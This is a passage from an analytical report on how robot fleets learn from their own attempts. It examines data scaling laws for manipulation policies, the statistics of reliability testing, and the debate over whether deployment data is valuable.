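A match's overlap is 1 if it contains the whole sequence and a fraction if it contains only part. Suppose robots keep toppling the lid as they place it on the box. Each failure adds weight to recordings in which another robot placed the lid properly, and the policy never copies the failed movements. Once the problem stops, the added weight on a recording falls by 90% after 18 searches that don't match that recording.

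The method needs at least one robot to have got through the difficult moment. Otherwise, it has no good example to find and may train the policy on something irrelevant. This may be why small fleets did badly.

### Results at each fleet size

The team tried five jobs. Besides packing phones, the robots put two roses and a leaf in a vase, folded a T-shirt, and drove two screws into a stool. In the phone-charging job, they plugged a charger into a power strip, unplugged the cable from a phone and put the phone in its place. Each job had its own policy. Training on demonstrations brought the average success rate to 36.3%, and training on human corrections raised it to 81.0%. After that, people gave no more demonstrations or corrections, and training on the fleet's own experience raised the average to 97.3% at the largest fleet sizes.

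The table gives the percentage success rate before and after learning from fleets of different sizes. A dash means the team didn't test that combination.

| Job | Start | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
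| Stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone packing | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Larger fleets generally did better, but in every job the smallest fleet finished below the starting policy. For flowers and T-shirts, the drop was two or three trials out of 120, which could easily be chance. For phone packing, the success rate fell from 79% to 51%. A company that let the robots in a four-robot pilot learn from their own attempts in this way might end up with worse robots than it started with.

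The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much as 16. Sixteen robots working six times as long might have done just as well. But robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, and a larger fleet covers more of those differences.

The team also compared its method with its own version of RECAP, which reached 75% on phone packing. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the RECAP version had a single round of training with 458 new attempts, while the 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts in a day.

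### What 120 trials can establish

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had collected none of the training data. The phone-packing policy failed 25 times before learning from the data of 96 robots and twice afterward.

Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 71% to 85% for the starting policy and 94% to 99.5% for the final one. Because the test robots were new to the policy, the result also shows that the skill carries over to other machines of the same model.

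The trials are much less informative about small differences between good policies. The policy from 64 robots failed six times and the one from 96 failed twice. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a quarter of the time. Failures fell from 16 to 9 to 6 to 2 as the number of robots rose from 16 to 96, and that overall trend is solid, but the last drop could be chance. The intervals also cover only chance variation in the trials, not how much the result would vary if the team trained the policy again from the same starting point.

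The failure rate matters more to a buyer than the success rate, and it is still very uncertain. The interval for the final policy runs from about one failure in 200 attempts to one in 17. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team would need about 3,000 consecutive successes. At two and a half minutes each, that would take one robot 125 hours, not counting resets. Even then, repeating the task with the same phone would not show how well the policy works with a different box.

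People controlling the same robots remotely succeeded in 75% of their phone-packing trials, with individuals ranging from 25% to 95%. The final policy was therefore more reliable than the average remote operator, but the test didn't compare it with people packing phones by hand.

### The people who keep the cycle going

The final stage of phone packing needed no human movements, but people still had to judge all 9,834 attempts and do nearly as many resets. A typical attempt lasted 3.2 minutes and a typical full cycle 4.1 minutes, leaving just under a minute between attempts. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute. If each gap kept one person fully occupied, about 22 people would have been working at any moment, or one for every four or five robots. That is far fewer than teleoperation requires, which is at least one operator per robot, but the staff still has to grow with the fleet.

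People also built the starting policy. The correction stage for phone packing produced 978 successful attempts, in which humans controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded time. Physical Intelligence likewise relies on people to judge attempts, intervene and reset the scene.

A fault, usually a computer or network problem, interrupted at least one of the 96 robots every 22 minutes on average. But the system could restart one robot's software while the others kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. If every fault had forced the whole fleet to restart for ten minutes, the fleet would have made about a quarter fewer attempts that day. A person still had to fix hardware faults, and one robot was out of action for 72 minutes.

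Sometimes an existing record can be used to filter training data. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan et al., 2025) describes Scanford, a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera that spent two weeks photographing shelves in Stanford's East Asia Library. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers on the spines. Nobody had to label the training images, because software checked the model's answers against the library catalogue. The software kept a photograph only if the books, and their order on the shelf, matched the catalogue closely enough.

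Training on the photographs that passed raised the share of test images the model read correctly from 32.0% to 71.8%. The robot needed human help 26 times in ten days, for less than five minutes each time. Twelve of those times were on a single day, when it was working among unusually low shelves. The robot saved librarians an estimated 18.7 hours of scanning.

Checking against the catalogue is convenient, but it biases what the model learns. The check rejected 39% of the photographs, presumably including many of the books that the model was worst at reading. This may partly explain why most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of data. Scanford's training also improved only its reading, and its arm kept moving through preset heights. Few physical jobs have anything as convenient as a catalogue to check against. A robot that folds shirts, for example, would need another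 way to tell whether the collar is straight.

### Compounding or a one-time gain

The experiments show clearly that robots can improve from their own attempts, but they provide much less evidence that one improvement leads to the next, or that better policies let robots take on new work.

In the fleet-size comparison, every fleet started from the same policy for each job, so the 96 robots didn't build on what the 64 had learned. Each run lasted only seven or eight hours, and the researchers tested the policy once training had converged, which suggests that progress had largely levelled off within a day. Physical Intelligence did build one round on another, but it reports only two rounds. Success at folding T-shirts and shorts was close to its maximum after the first round, though speed kept improving, while box assembly became more reliable in both rounds.

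These experiments also provide little evidence that learning one job helps with the next. Collective Experience Learning trained a separate policy for each task. *Learning While Deploying* trained one policy on eight tasks but tested it only on those eight. The best evidence of wider benefit comes from the library, where practice on book spines also made the model more accurate at reading difficult text elsewhere, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. The researchers set the fleet sizes themselves in all of these experiments, so a better policy never led anyone to deploy more robots.

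A fleet that learns from its failures also has fewer of them to learn from as its policy improves, unless it keeps growing or moves on to work that it can't yet do well. At 24 attempts a minute, the phone-packing fleet would fail about 300 times an hour with its starting policy and only 24 times with its final one. If it failed once in 1,000 attempts, it would fail once or twice an hour.

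## How much performance each additional hour of data buys

A fleet that seldom fails can still learn from its successes, and a developer can always record more demonstrations. Whether either is worth the money depends on how quickly errors fall as the data grow. Many measurements of robot learning roughly follow a power law:

error = k × D^(−α)

The error is kD^(−α), where D is the amount of data, k is a constant for the task, and α is the data exponent. Multiplying the data by r multiplies the error by r^(−α), so halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data.

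Suppose a policy trained on 1,000 hours fails 16% of the time. Cutting that to 8% takes 4,000 hours if α is 0.5 and 16,000 if it is 0.25. If α is 0.1, it takes about a million hours, roughly what AgiBot's data subsidiary had collected by August 2026. Going from 8% to 4% multiplies the hours by the same factor again.

Researchers measure D in hours, demonstrations, objects or rooms, and use "error" for anything from a slightly wrong finger position to a dropped phone. An exponent measured for one combination of data unit and error is weak evidence of the exponent for another.

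### Prediction error keeps falling

When Generalist AI announced GEN-0, it reported a law of this kind:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements, or trajectories, in the initial training, and D_c is a constant. L is the next-action prediction error, which measures how far the model's predicted movements are from those in recordings it hasn't trained on. The company trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks. More initial training reduced the error on all 16. The company says it can use the law to predict how well a model would handle clothes after a billion trajectories. Its write-up gives the form of the law but not the value of α, which a buyer would need to work out the cost of halving the error again.

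The trend seems to have continued. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports that prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of training. But the company also changed the model's design and training methods during that time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to data.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, ran a cleaner test. They trained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working, and measured how well it predicted hand movements in other videos. The results fit a logarithmic law almost perfectly:

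L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling of the data. It would reach zero at around three million hours, so the formula must stop holding before that.

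The team then gave each version a few teleoperated demonstrations and tested it on five tasks using a real robot with human-like hands: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

### "No evidence of diminishing returns"

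Zheng and colleagues conclude that there was "no evidence of diminishing returns" in the range they tested. That is fair if returns are measured per doubling of the data, but the gain from each additional hour shrank a great deal as the dataset grew.

Under a logarithmic law, score = a + b × ln(D), where D is hours of data, every doubling adds the same number of points, but each extra hour adds b/D. The score rose by 0.41 over 4.3 doublings, or about 0.095 per doubling. A gain of that size takes 1,000 extra hours when starting from 1,000 hours, and 10,000 when starting from 10,000. First-person video costs very roughly 90 yuan an hour to record and process, so doubling the data costs about 90,000 yuan at 1,000 hours and 90 million yuan at a million hours.

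A much larger experiment had similar results. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, gives scores for Dyna Robotics' DYNA-2 model after training on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video. After some further training on robot data, its average scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. The last 900,000 hours raised the average by 8 points, the same gain as from the first 9,000 additional hours, so each hour added a hundredth as much. Dyna Robotics says it sees a path to ten million hours, which would add about 11 points if the gain matched the average of the previous three tenfold increases.

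Average performance across tasks can hide sudden jumps on individual ones. DYNA-2 never turned the key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller runs would have expected it to keep failing.

Under a logarithmic law, a company has to keep collecting data faster to improve at a constant rate, which is one reason the growth of the fleet matters. A company with 500,000 hours of data that adds a steady 10,000 a week, about Generalist AI's average over the winter of 2025–26, doubles its data in just under a year. The next doubling takes almost two years.

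A logarithmic law for success can't hold indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%. Applied to the robot scores in *EgoScale*, it predicts a score of 1.03 out of 1 at 200,000 hours. A power law for the gap between the score and 1, passing through the same endpoint scores of 0.30 and 0.71, has an α of about 0.29 and predicts a score of 0.85. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the tested range.

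### Familiar rooms and strange ones

The value of extra data also depends on the conditions the robot faces. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, then gave every model the same robot demonstrations, 50 for each of 50 simulated tabletop tasks. It tested the models in three conditions. The first matched the demonstrations, the second changed the background and the table's surface, and the third and hardest also changed the lighting and table height and added clutter.

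For one version of the model, each tenfold increase in human video, up to 10,000 hours, raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points in the familiar scene, 15.9 with new backgrounds and 10.2 in the hardest condition. A better version succeeded 87.9% of the time in the familiar scene without any human video, and 50,000 hours made almost no difference there. But going from 100 to 50,000 hours raised its success rate from 49.1% to 73.2% with new backgrounds and from 21.5% to 42.9% in the hardest condition.

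A developer who tested only in the familiar scene would have concluded that the video was useless. Training on larger datasets also used larger batches, so some of the gain may come from extra computing.

Human video can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations a developer needs. In tests with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better with 5 robot demonstrations per task than a model trained without the video did with 50.

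On real robots, the size of the gain depended on the test. When Ma and colleagues changed the tablecloth and lighting, a model trained on robot demonstrations without human video averaged 2.5% success on four tasks, while one also trained on 50,000 hours of human video averaged 67.5%. In a separate test on 20 tasks, with no task-specific training, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success only from 20.0% to 30.5%.

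### Where demonstrations stopped helping

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, found that adding data eventually seemed to stop improving performance. They taught a two-armed robot to fold clothes using up to 160 hours of expert demonstrations. It succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours, 84% with 120 and 82% with 160.

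Increasing the data from 30 to 120 hours cut the failure rate from 66% to 16%, which corresponds to an α of about 1. If that trend had continued, the failure rate would have fallen to 12% at 160 hours, but the robot failed 18% of the time. Chance could produce that six-point gap if each policy had a hundred trials, and the last step added only a third more data. The evidence for a plateau is therefore weaker than the evidence for the earlier improvement.

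Still, the researchers argue plausibly that by 120 hours the demonstrations covered the task as experts perform it, and that the remaining failures came from situations that the robot got into but the experts did not.

They therefore collected human corrections while robots worked through whole chores, and retrained the policy on equal numbers of corrections and expert demonstrations. Each sub-task in a chore got at least 5% of the corrections, and most of the rest went to the sub-tasks where the robot failed most. Over three rounds, success at folding rose from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93%.

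The 93% is higher than any amount of demonstrations achieved in the first experiment. But the corrections started from a different policy, trained on ten sub-tasks, not the one that levelled off at 84%. The team also didn't try giving that 58% policy the same amount of extra demonstrations. Corrections therefore seem to be worth more than demonstrations at this stage, but the team didn't measure how much more.

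### The cost of precision

Fitting parts together is harder to learn than folding, and robots that build robots would have to do a lot of it. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many demonstrations a simulated arm needs to push a square peg into a square hole as the gap between them shrinks. At each gap, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with an exponent of 0.72 for a 10-millimetre gap and 0.19 for a 4-millimetre gap. Halving the failure rate therefore took 2.6 times the data at 10 millimetres and 38 times the data at 4 millimetres.

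The researchers then fitted a law for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate with a gap of P millimetres:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the target success rate. The number c is the limit of the system's precision, which was 2.35 millimetres for the peg. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and N grows even faster because the left side is a logarithm.

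The fitted constants agree with the paper's other results if the logarithms are base 2. Assuming that, 90% success takes about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 millimetres, 12,000 at 7, 300,000 at 5 and almost 30 million at 4. The larger numbers are extrapolations, since typical training sets in the study had 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Even so, they show why a developer near the limit should stop collecting demonstrations and change something else.

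Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised the limit from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, so adding one to a robot that lacks it could help more than any number of extra demonstrations. Using cleaner demonstrations lowered the limit to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrations came from a program that made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. A second program went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts were better for training because the right next move was easier to work out from the camera images.

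All these results come from simulated robots that learned only by imitation. Older methods achieve high precision without demonstrations by modelling the robot and its surroundings mathematically. A factory could use these methods for tight fits and learned policies for the rest.

### Variety beats repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that the variety of training data matters more than its volume. Lin, Hu and colleagues used handheld grippers to collect over 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of pouring water and of placing a computer mouse on its pad, and tested the resulting policies on real robots in new places with new objects. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score followed a power law in the number of training places and objects, but not in the number of demonstrations.

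One test used more than 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, with four objects in each. Performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, so the rest added almost nothing. Robots trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places, with a different object in each place, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. Four people could collect that much data for each of two tasks in an afternoon.

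The last few points take much more data. The researchers reached a score of 0.93 on the mouse task with 32 combinations of place and object, and predicted that 0.99 would take 1,191. That prediction implies an α of roughly 0.5.

*Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports higher exponents for real robots trained on 1 to 16 kinds of object and tested on others. α was about 0.76 for throwing away rubbish and 0.72 for fetching drinks. But curves that level off fitted the data better than a power law, so extrapolating these exponents to thousands of objects is risky.

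*Open-HumanWAM* separates variety from hours more directly. In one series of datasets, every size covered the same 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, so more hours meant more repetition. In the other, variety grew with size, starting from 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours. Both series ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset. With new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours added 4.7 points more when variety also grew. Because the two series share an endpoint, the fitted slopes imply that training on the narrow 100-hour dataset gave a score about 8 points lower than training on the varied one.

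*HumanScale* (2026) compared human video with robot data at equal hours, up to 5,000. It found that human video was better for initial training, especially for coping with unfamiliar conditions, even though it contains no robot. Variety may also help explain this result, which *HumanScale* calls preliminary.

### Models too small for their data

A performance curve can flatten because the model is too small to benefit from more data. GEN-0 versions with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) soon stopped improving, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. In *The Curse of Precision*, a small network learning to roll a ball at a target showed no clear scaling law until the researchers enlarged it.

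Once a model is big enough, data may matter more than size. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) compared training on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, as well as models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters. More data and larger models both reduced prediction error, but data made a bigger difference. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a review of earlier studies, reports an average exponent of 0.246 for model size, so halving the error takes a model about 17 times as large.

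Large models help most when demonstrations are scarce. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), increasing a robot policy's pretrained model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters raised success on one set of tasks from 39.4% to 77.4%, with only five demonstrations per task. The advantage generally shrank as demonstrations were added. Knowledge from text and images can evidently replace some robot data, so the number of hours a skill requires depends partly on the pretrained model.

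### Prediction error, test success and reliability

People often conflate three measures of performance when they make claims about scaling. Prediction error is how far a model's predicted movements differ from recorded ones. Test success is the share of attempts that a robot completes in an experiment. Reliability at work is how rarely the robot fails over weeks of real work, including in situations nobody thought to test.

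Prediction error can be measured without a robot, but it is an uncertain guide to success. Zheng and colleagues found that the two were closely correlated, but they used only five dataset sizes, and any two measures that both improve steadily with data will look closely related. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often didn't match real performance, and *The Curse of Precision* reports the same problem in simulation.

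A model can predict every recorded movement fairly well and still go wrong when it acts on its own, because each small mistake changes its next inputs. It can also go wrong when there are several good ways to do something. For example, a model that averages a left-handed and a right-handed grasp may have a low prediction error but miss the object. Generalist AI therefore also measures whether a model's movements stay close to recorded ones. In a comparison of models trained on eight different datasets, the one with the highest prediction error on practical tasks did best on this second measure.

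The measured success rate, in turn, depends on the test conditions. Xu and colleagues found that a policy that folded clothes successfully 85% of the time with varied garments and starting positions could exceed 95% under the conditions it had trained on.

Long runs tell us more about reliability than a percentage from a short test. Generalist AI reports that, without help, GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times and folded 86 T-shirts in a row. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would have almost no chance of packing blocks 1,800 times without a failure, so GEN-1 must be much better than that at packing blocks. But a robot with a 99% success rate would fold 86 shirts in a row 42% of the time, so the shirt run doesn't show that GEN-1 is any better than 99% at folding. The company chose which runs to publish, and it acknowledges that some jobs need even higher success rates.

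No scaling law yet covers reliability at work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing laws mostly describe how policies improve before deployment, or how one attempt improves with more computation. They don't directly describe a robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skill, as a flywheel requires. The nearest measurement is probably the phone-packing experiment, in which failures in 120 trials fell from 16 to 6 as the fleet grew from 16 robots to 64. That corresponds to an α of about 0.7, for one job over one day.

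The table lists the fitted laws, along with rough exponents calculated from published results where the researchers didn't fit one.

| Source | What increased | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Trajectories in initial training | Error in predicting movements | Power law, (D_c / D)^α |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video, 1,000–20,000 hours | Error in predicting human hand movements | 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D) |
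| Zheng and colleagues | The same | Average score on five real-robot tasks | 0.30 to 0.71; α about 0.29 from the endpoints |
| topicqueue, on DYNA-2 | Human video, 1,000 to 1 million hours | Average score on 14 tasks | About 11 points per tenfold increase |
| Ma and colleagues | Human video, 100–10,000 hours | Success in simulation | 4.4 points per tenfold increase in familiar scenes, 15.9 with new backgrounds, 10.2 in the hardest condition |
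| Xu and colleagues | Expert demonstrations, 30–160 hours | Success at folding clothes | α about 1 up to 120 hours, then no gain |
| *The Curse of Precision* | Demonstrations | Failure rate at inserting a peg in simulation | α = 0.72 with a 10 mm gap, 0.19 with 4 mm |
| Lin and colleagues | Combinations of place and object, 1–32 | Gap to a perfect score in new places with new objects | Power law; α roughly 0.5 for the mouse task |
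| Wu and colleagues | Kinds of object, 1–16 | Gap to a perfect score with new objects | α = 0.72 and 0.76, but curves that level off fit better |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Robots practising, 16–64 | Failure rate at packing a phone | α about 0.7 |

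## Whether robots at work produce the data that learning needs

A fleet of 100,000 robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, would record 300 million hours in that time, about 600 times as much as Generalist AI used to train GEN-1. In four months, it would collect the 100 million hours that Yao Maoqing, the head of AgiBot's data subsidiary, thinks developers need. He expects that much data to give robots a 70–80% success rate on common tasks, according to Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026).

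Adding the equivalent of GEN-1's training set every year would require only one recorded hour in 600 to improve the model. A fleet of welding robots might fall short of even that rate.

### The useful fraction

The Stanford library robot provides one of the few measurements of how much a model benefits from data that a robot collects while working. Grannen and colleagues found that 61% of the robot's photographs passed the catalogue check, but most of the benefit came from the first hour and a half of six hours of scanning. The model was learning to read book spines, so the result could be quite different for a policy that moves an arm.

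The useful fraction also depends on what the model has already learned. Another six hours in the same aisles would yield thousands more correctly labelled photographs but probably improve the model very little. *Teach and Grow* proposes to account for this by giving each stored attempt a weight between 0 and 1, based on how reliable the record is, how much it covers that other records don't, and whether the robot can find it and apply it again in a new scene. The weights add up to the robot's "effective reusable experience", so two robots with equally long logs can have very different totals. Nobody has yet used this measure to value a working fleet's recordings.

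Repetition may even be harmful. *ATHENA* (2026), which presents a method for selecting robot training data, cites evidence that large but redundant datasets can make VLAs worse. But a small amount of the right data can help a lot. Chef Robotics, which makes robots for food production, reports in *Building a general purpose physical AI system for food manipulation part 3* that 4.5% more training data raised its success rate at assembling burgers from 75% to 91.3%. For the quantity of data alone to explain that gain, the data exponent α would have to be about 24, but most of the exponents in the previous section were below 1. The gain must have depended on the kind of data the company added, which was recordings of the system's own successful runs.

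*Physical AI* recommends dividing a robot's data collection between common situations, situations where the model is uncertain, and rare risks or new tasks. It also recommends using new recordings for training only if they pass a quality check. The monograph cites a study in which, for some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than many of the robot's own attempts.

### The case that deployment data is overrated

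Chris Paxton, a roboticist who has worked for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, set out the sceptical case in July 2026 in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. He says most useful jobs require a success rate between 97% and 99.9%. The easiest way to reach that rate is to narrow the job so that the same parts arrive in the same place under the same lights. But the robot's recordings of such a narrow job contain little that applies to other jobs.

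To show how much data is missing, Paxton counts the numbers needed to describe a robot and its surroundings. Describing a two-armed mobile robot takes 18 numbers, which give the position of its body, arms and grippers, and each object adds six. If each number can take only ten values, there are 10²⁴ possible arrangements with one object and 10⁷⁸ with ten, which is close to the number of atoms in the known universe.

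The calculation makes learning look harder than it is. Paxton acknowledges that only a small part of this space matters, and neighbouring arrangements usually call for similar movements. If robots had to sample the space evenly, 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places could not have taught a robot to pour water in new places. But even without the huge numbers, his point holds that a robot that spends all year in one small part of the space won't learn about the rest.

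Paxton also argues that useful failures become rare as a policy improves. His example is a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which he considers impressive but slow. Because the failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, each robot now supplies about a fifth as many examples of what still goes wrong. And when a deployed robot does fail, somebody fixes the problem and work resumes, whereas a team collecting data on purpose could try the same awkward grasp in twenty variations.

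Paxton says that Kyle Vedder of Physical Intelligence has made similar points in a shorter post. Physical Intelligence has a commercial reason to favour breadth, since it supplies general models to companies that specialise in deploying robots. If the recordings from each job mattered most, those companies would need its models less. Still, Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview with two Physical Intelligence researchers, describes real-world deployment and learning from experience as priorities.

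### How quickly failures run out

A robot working 3,000 hours a year on a one-minute task makes 180,000 attempts.

| Success rate | Failures per robot per year | Robots needed for 18,000 failures a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 18,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 1,800 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 180 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 18 | 1,000 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes robots fail a tenth as often, so it takes ten times as many robots to produce the same number of failures to learn from. A fleet that doubles every year takes about 3.3 years to grow tenfold.

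Even at 99.9% success, 100,000 robots would produce 18 million failures a year, more than any engineering team could look at. The difficulty is getting enough examples of each particular failure. If a certain kind of torn packaging makes a robot fail once in a million attempts, collecting 100 examples takes about 556 robot-years. The full fleet would take two days if every robot did this job, while a pilot with 50 robots would take 11 years.

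The number of different jobs matters just as much. If the 100,000 robots are spread evenly over 1,000 jobs, each job has 100 robots. Collecting the 100 examples then takes more than five years, unless experience from one job helps with another.

### The case for learning in production

Markus Wulfmeier argues the opposite in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*. He left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, which announced his appointment in April 2026. In his view, simulation, video and teleoperation can produce an impressive demonstration, but a robot can reach 99.9% reliability only by working for real customers. The problems that remain after the demonstration come from many rare situations that nobody can predict, so engineers have to wait for them to happen.

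He also thinks robotics already has its own version of internet data, because working robots produce recordings as a by-product, though companies throw most of them away.

The comparison between the internet and recordings from robots at work is only partly convincing. The internet is varied because a huge number of people wrote about whatever interested them, whereas a warehouse robot's recordings vary only as much as the goods and mishaps in that warehouse. Much of the internet was also public, while robots' work recordings are not.

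Wulfmeier has a better answer to the shortage of failures. Nomagic surrounds its VLA with older, conventionally engineered software that catches mistakes and enforces safety. Suppose the model alone succeeds 95% of the time and the surrounding software recovers from 49 of every 50 failures. The customer then sees a 99.9% success rate and 180 failures per robot per year, while the engineers have 9,000 model failures to study, 50 times as many. This arrangement also eases the cold start, since Nomagic can deploy the model before it is reliable. The supply of failures still shrinks as the model improves.

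Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that aiming the VLA at common trouble spots roughly halved the interventions caused by robots in live operation. This early evidence supports the claim that production data can improve a production job. It can't show that production is the only way to reach 99.9%, and Nomagic acknowledges that its VLA doesn't yet reach that level without the surrounding software.

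Nomagic benefits if Wulfmeier is right, because it already has a fleet making millions of picks a month, and he says his approach isn't suitable for a brand-new start-up. *From generalists to specialists*, from the university robotics centre USC RASC, similarly argues that robots should collect and learn from their own experience where they work, because small changes in a scene or task can make even the best VLAs fail.

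Results from the start-up Sunday Robotics make the "only in production" part of the claim less certain. According to *Actuate 2026 takeaways*, the company's ACT-2 model succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts with nine types of garment, in 31 homes it had not been trained in and without adapting to any of them. That is about seven failures and, allowing for chance, the true failure rate is probably between one in 55 and one in 280. Training before deployment can evidently take a robot well past demonstration level, but ACT-2 still fails several times as often as Wulfmeier's standard allows.

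### Where robots meet something new

Tightly controlled jobs, such as pushing the same plug into the same socket, produce the least varied data. Paxton thinks they hardly need a flywheel, because a team can collect enough examples beforehand to cover nearly everything the robot will encounter. This matters for the replication loop because much of the work in a robot factory is of this kind. A factory could automate one station after another with data collected for each, and the main difficulty would be the number of different stations. Recordings from those stations might then add little to the skill of robots elsewhere.

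Handling mixed retail goods produces more varied data. Liu Lige, who heads warehouse robotics at JD Logistics, told Gasgoo that parcels in laboratories have standard shapes, while real warehouses have reflective packaging, floppy bags and tangled tape. A robot there sees new objects every day, though its job stays the same. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, recommends starting with such work and then expanding into related skills. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer.

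Homes vary in almost every respect, and Paxton calls them the most obvious source of a steady supply of new situations. But a home robot that only folds laundry encounters much less of that variety than one that also cooks and tidies. Repair work should offer even more variety, because two machines of the same model can arrive with different faults, stripped screws and earlier botched repairs. But repair is also much harder, and robots that can't do it produce few successes to learn from.

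Grannen and colleagues suggest choosing work just beyond the robot's current ability, borrowing the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from the psychology of teaching. The model has little to learn from work that is too easy, while work that is too hard requires so much human labelling and rescuing that the robot hardly collects data on its own. A job in the zone this year may be too easy next year, so a fleet has to keep changing jobs.

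Some of this variety may not have to come from robots. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), Eric Jang, who led AI development at the humanoid maker 1X, says models can adapt to a robot with little data from it after learning broad skills from other sources. He previously thought home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' homes. He describes a typical 2026 training collection as millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers and tens of thousands from teleoperated robots, plus a few hours of demonstrations on the robot being trained. If this approach keeps working, recordings made by people will supply most of the variety, and robot fleets will matter mainly for the rare problems that remain.

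### Why the recordings stay apart

Paxton expects the growing number of robots to solve the data problem eventually, provided companies can use and share what the robots record. Without sharing, 100 companies with 1,000 robots each would have to learn about every rare failure separately. A combined fleet could document the torn packaging in two days, while each company alone would need about 200 days.

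Data ownership is one obstacle. *Production Flywheels* (2026), a chapter of an online guide to robot data, advises manufacturers to specify in their contracts who owns the records of failures and recoveries and who may retrain a model on them. Recordings from a production line could reveal an unreleased product, the line's speed or its defect rate, so manufacturers have good reason to be strict. The robot supplier also wants to keep the data from competitors. Logistics Matters' *Nomagic hires chief scientist from Google DeepMind* (2026) describes Nomagic's collection of difficult cases, the "Library of Chaos", as proprietary.

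In homes, privacy is the bigger difficulty. An owner can agree to the cameras, but a visitor or a child may not know about them. Some people will accept cameras if they get something in return. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes a start-up, Shift, that in May 2026 offered to clean any New York City apartment for free. The cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the data to robotics companies. The offer may have been partly a publicity stunt, but people who bought a household robot at a discount would be making a similar exchange.

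Moving and storing the recordings would also be expensive. The phone-packing robots recorded about 30 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, one robot would produce 90,000 gigabytes a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would produce nine billion. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping one robot's year of recordings would cost $1,800 a month, which would exceed the $20,000 price of a 1X robot in less than a year. Companies can compress the video and have software on the robot select what to send. But software that looks for known signs of trouble, such as a stalled motor or a human takeover, will discard recordings of mistakes that nobody noticed.

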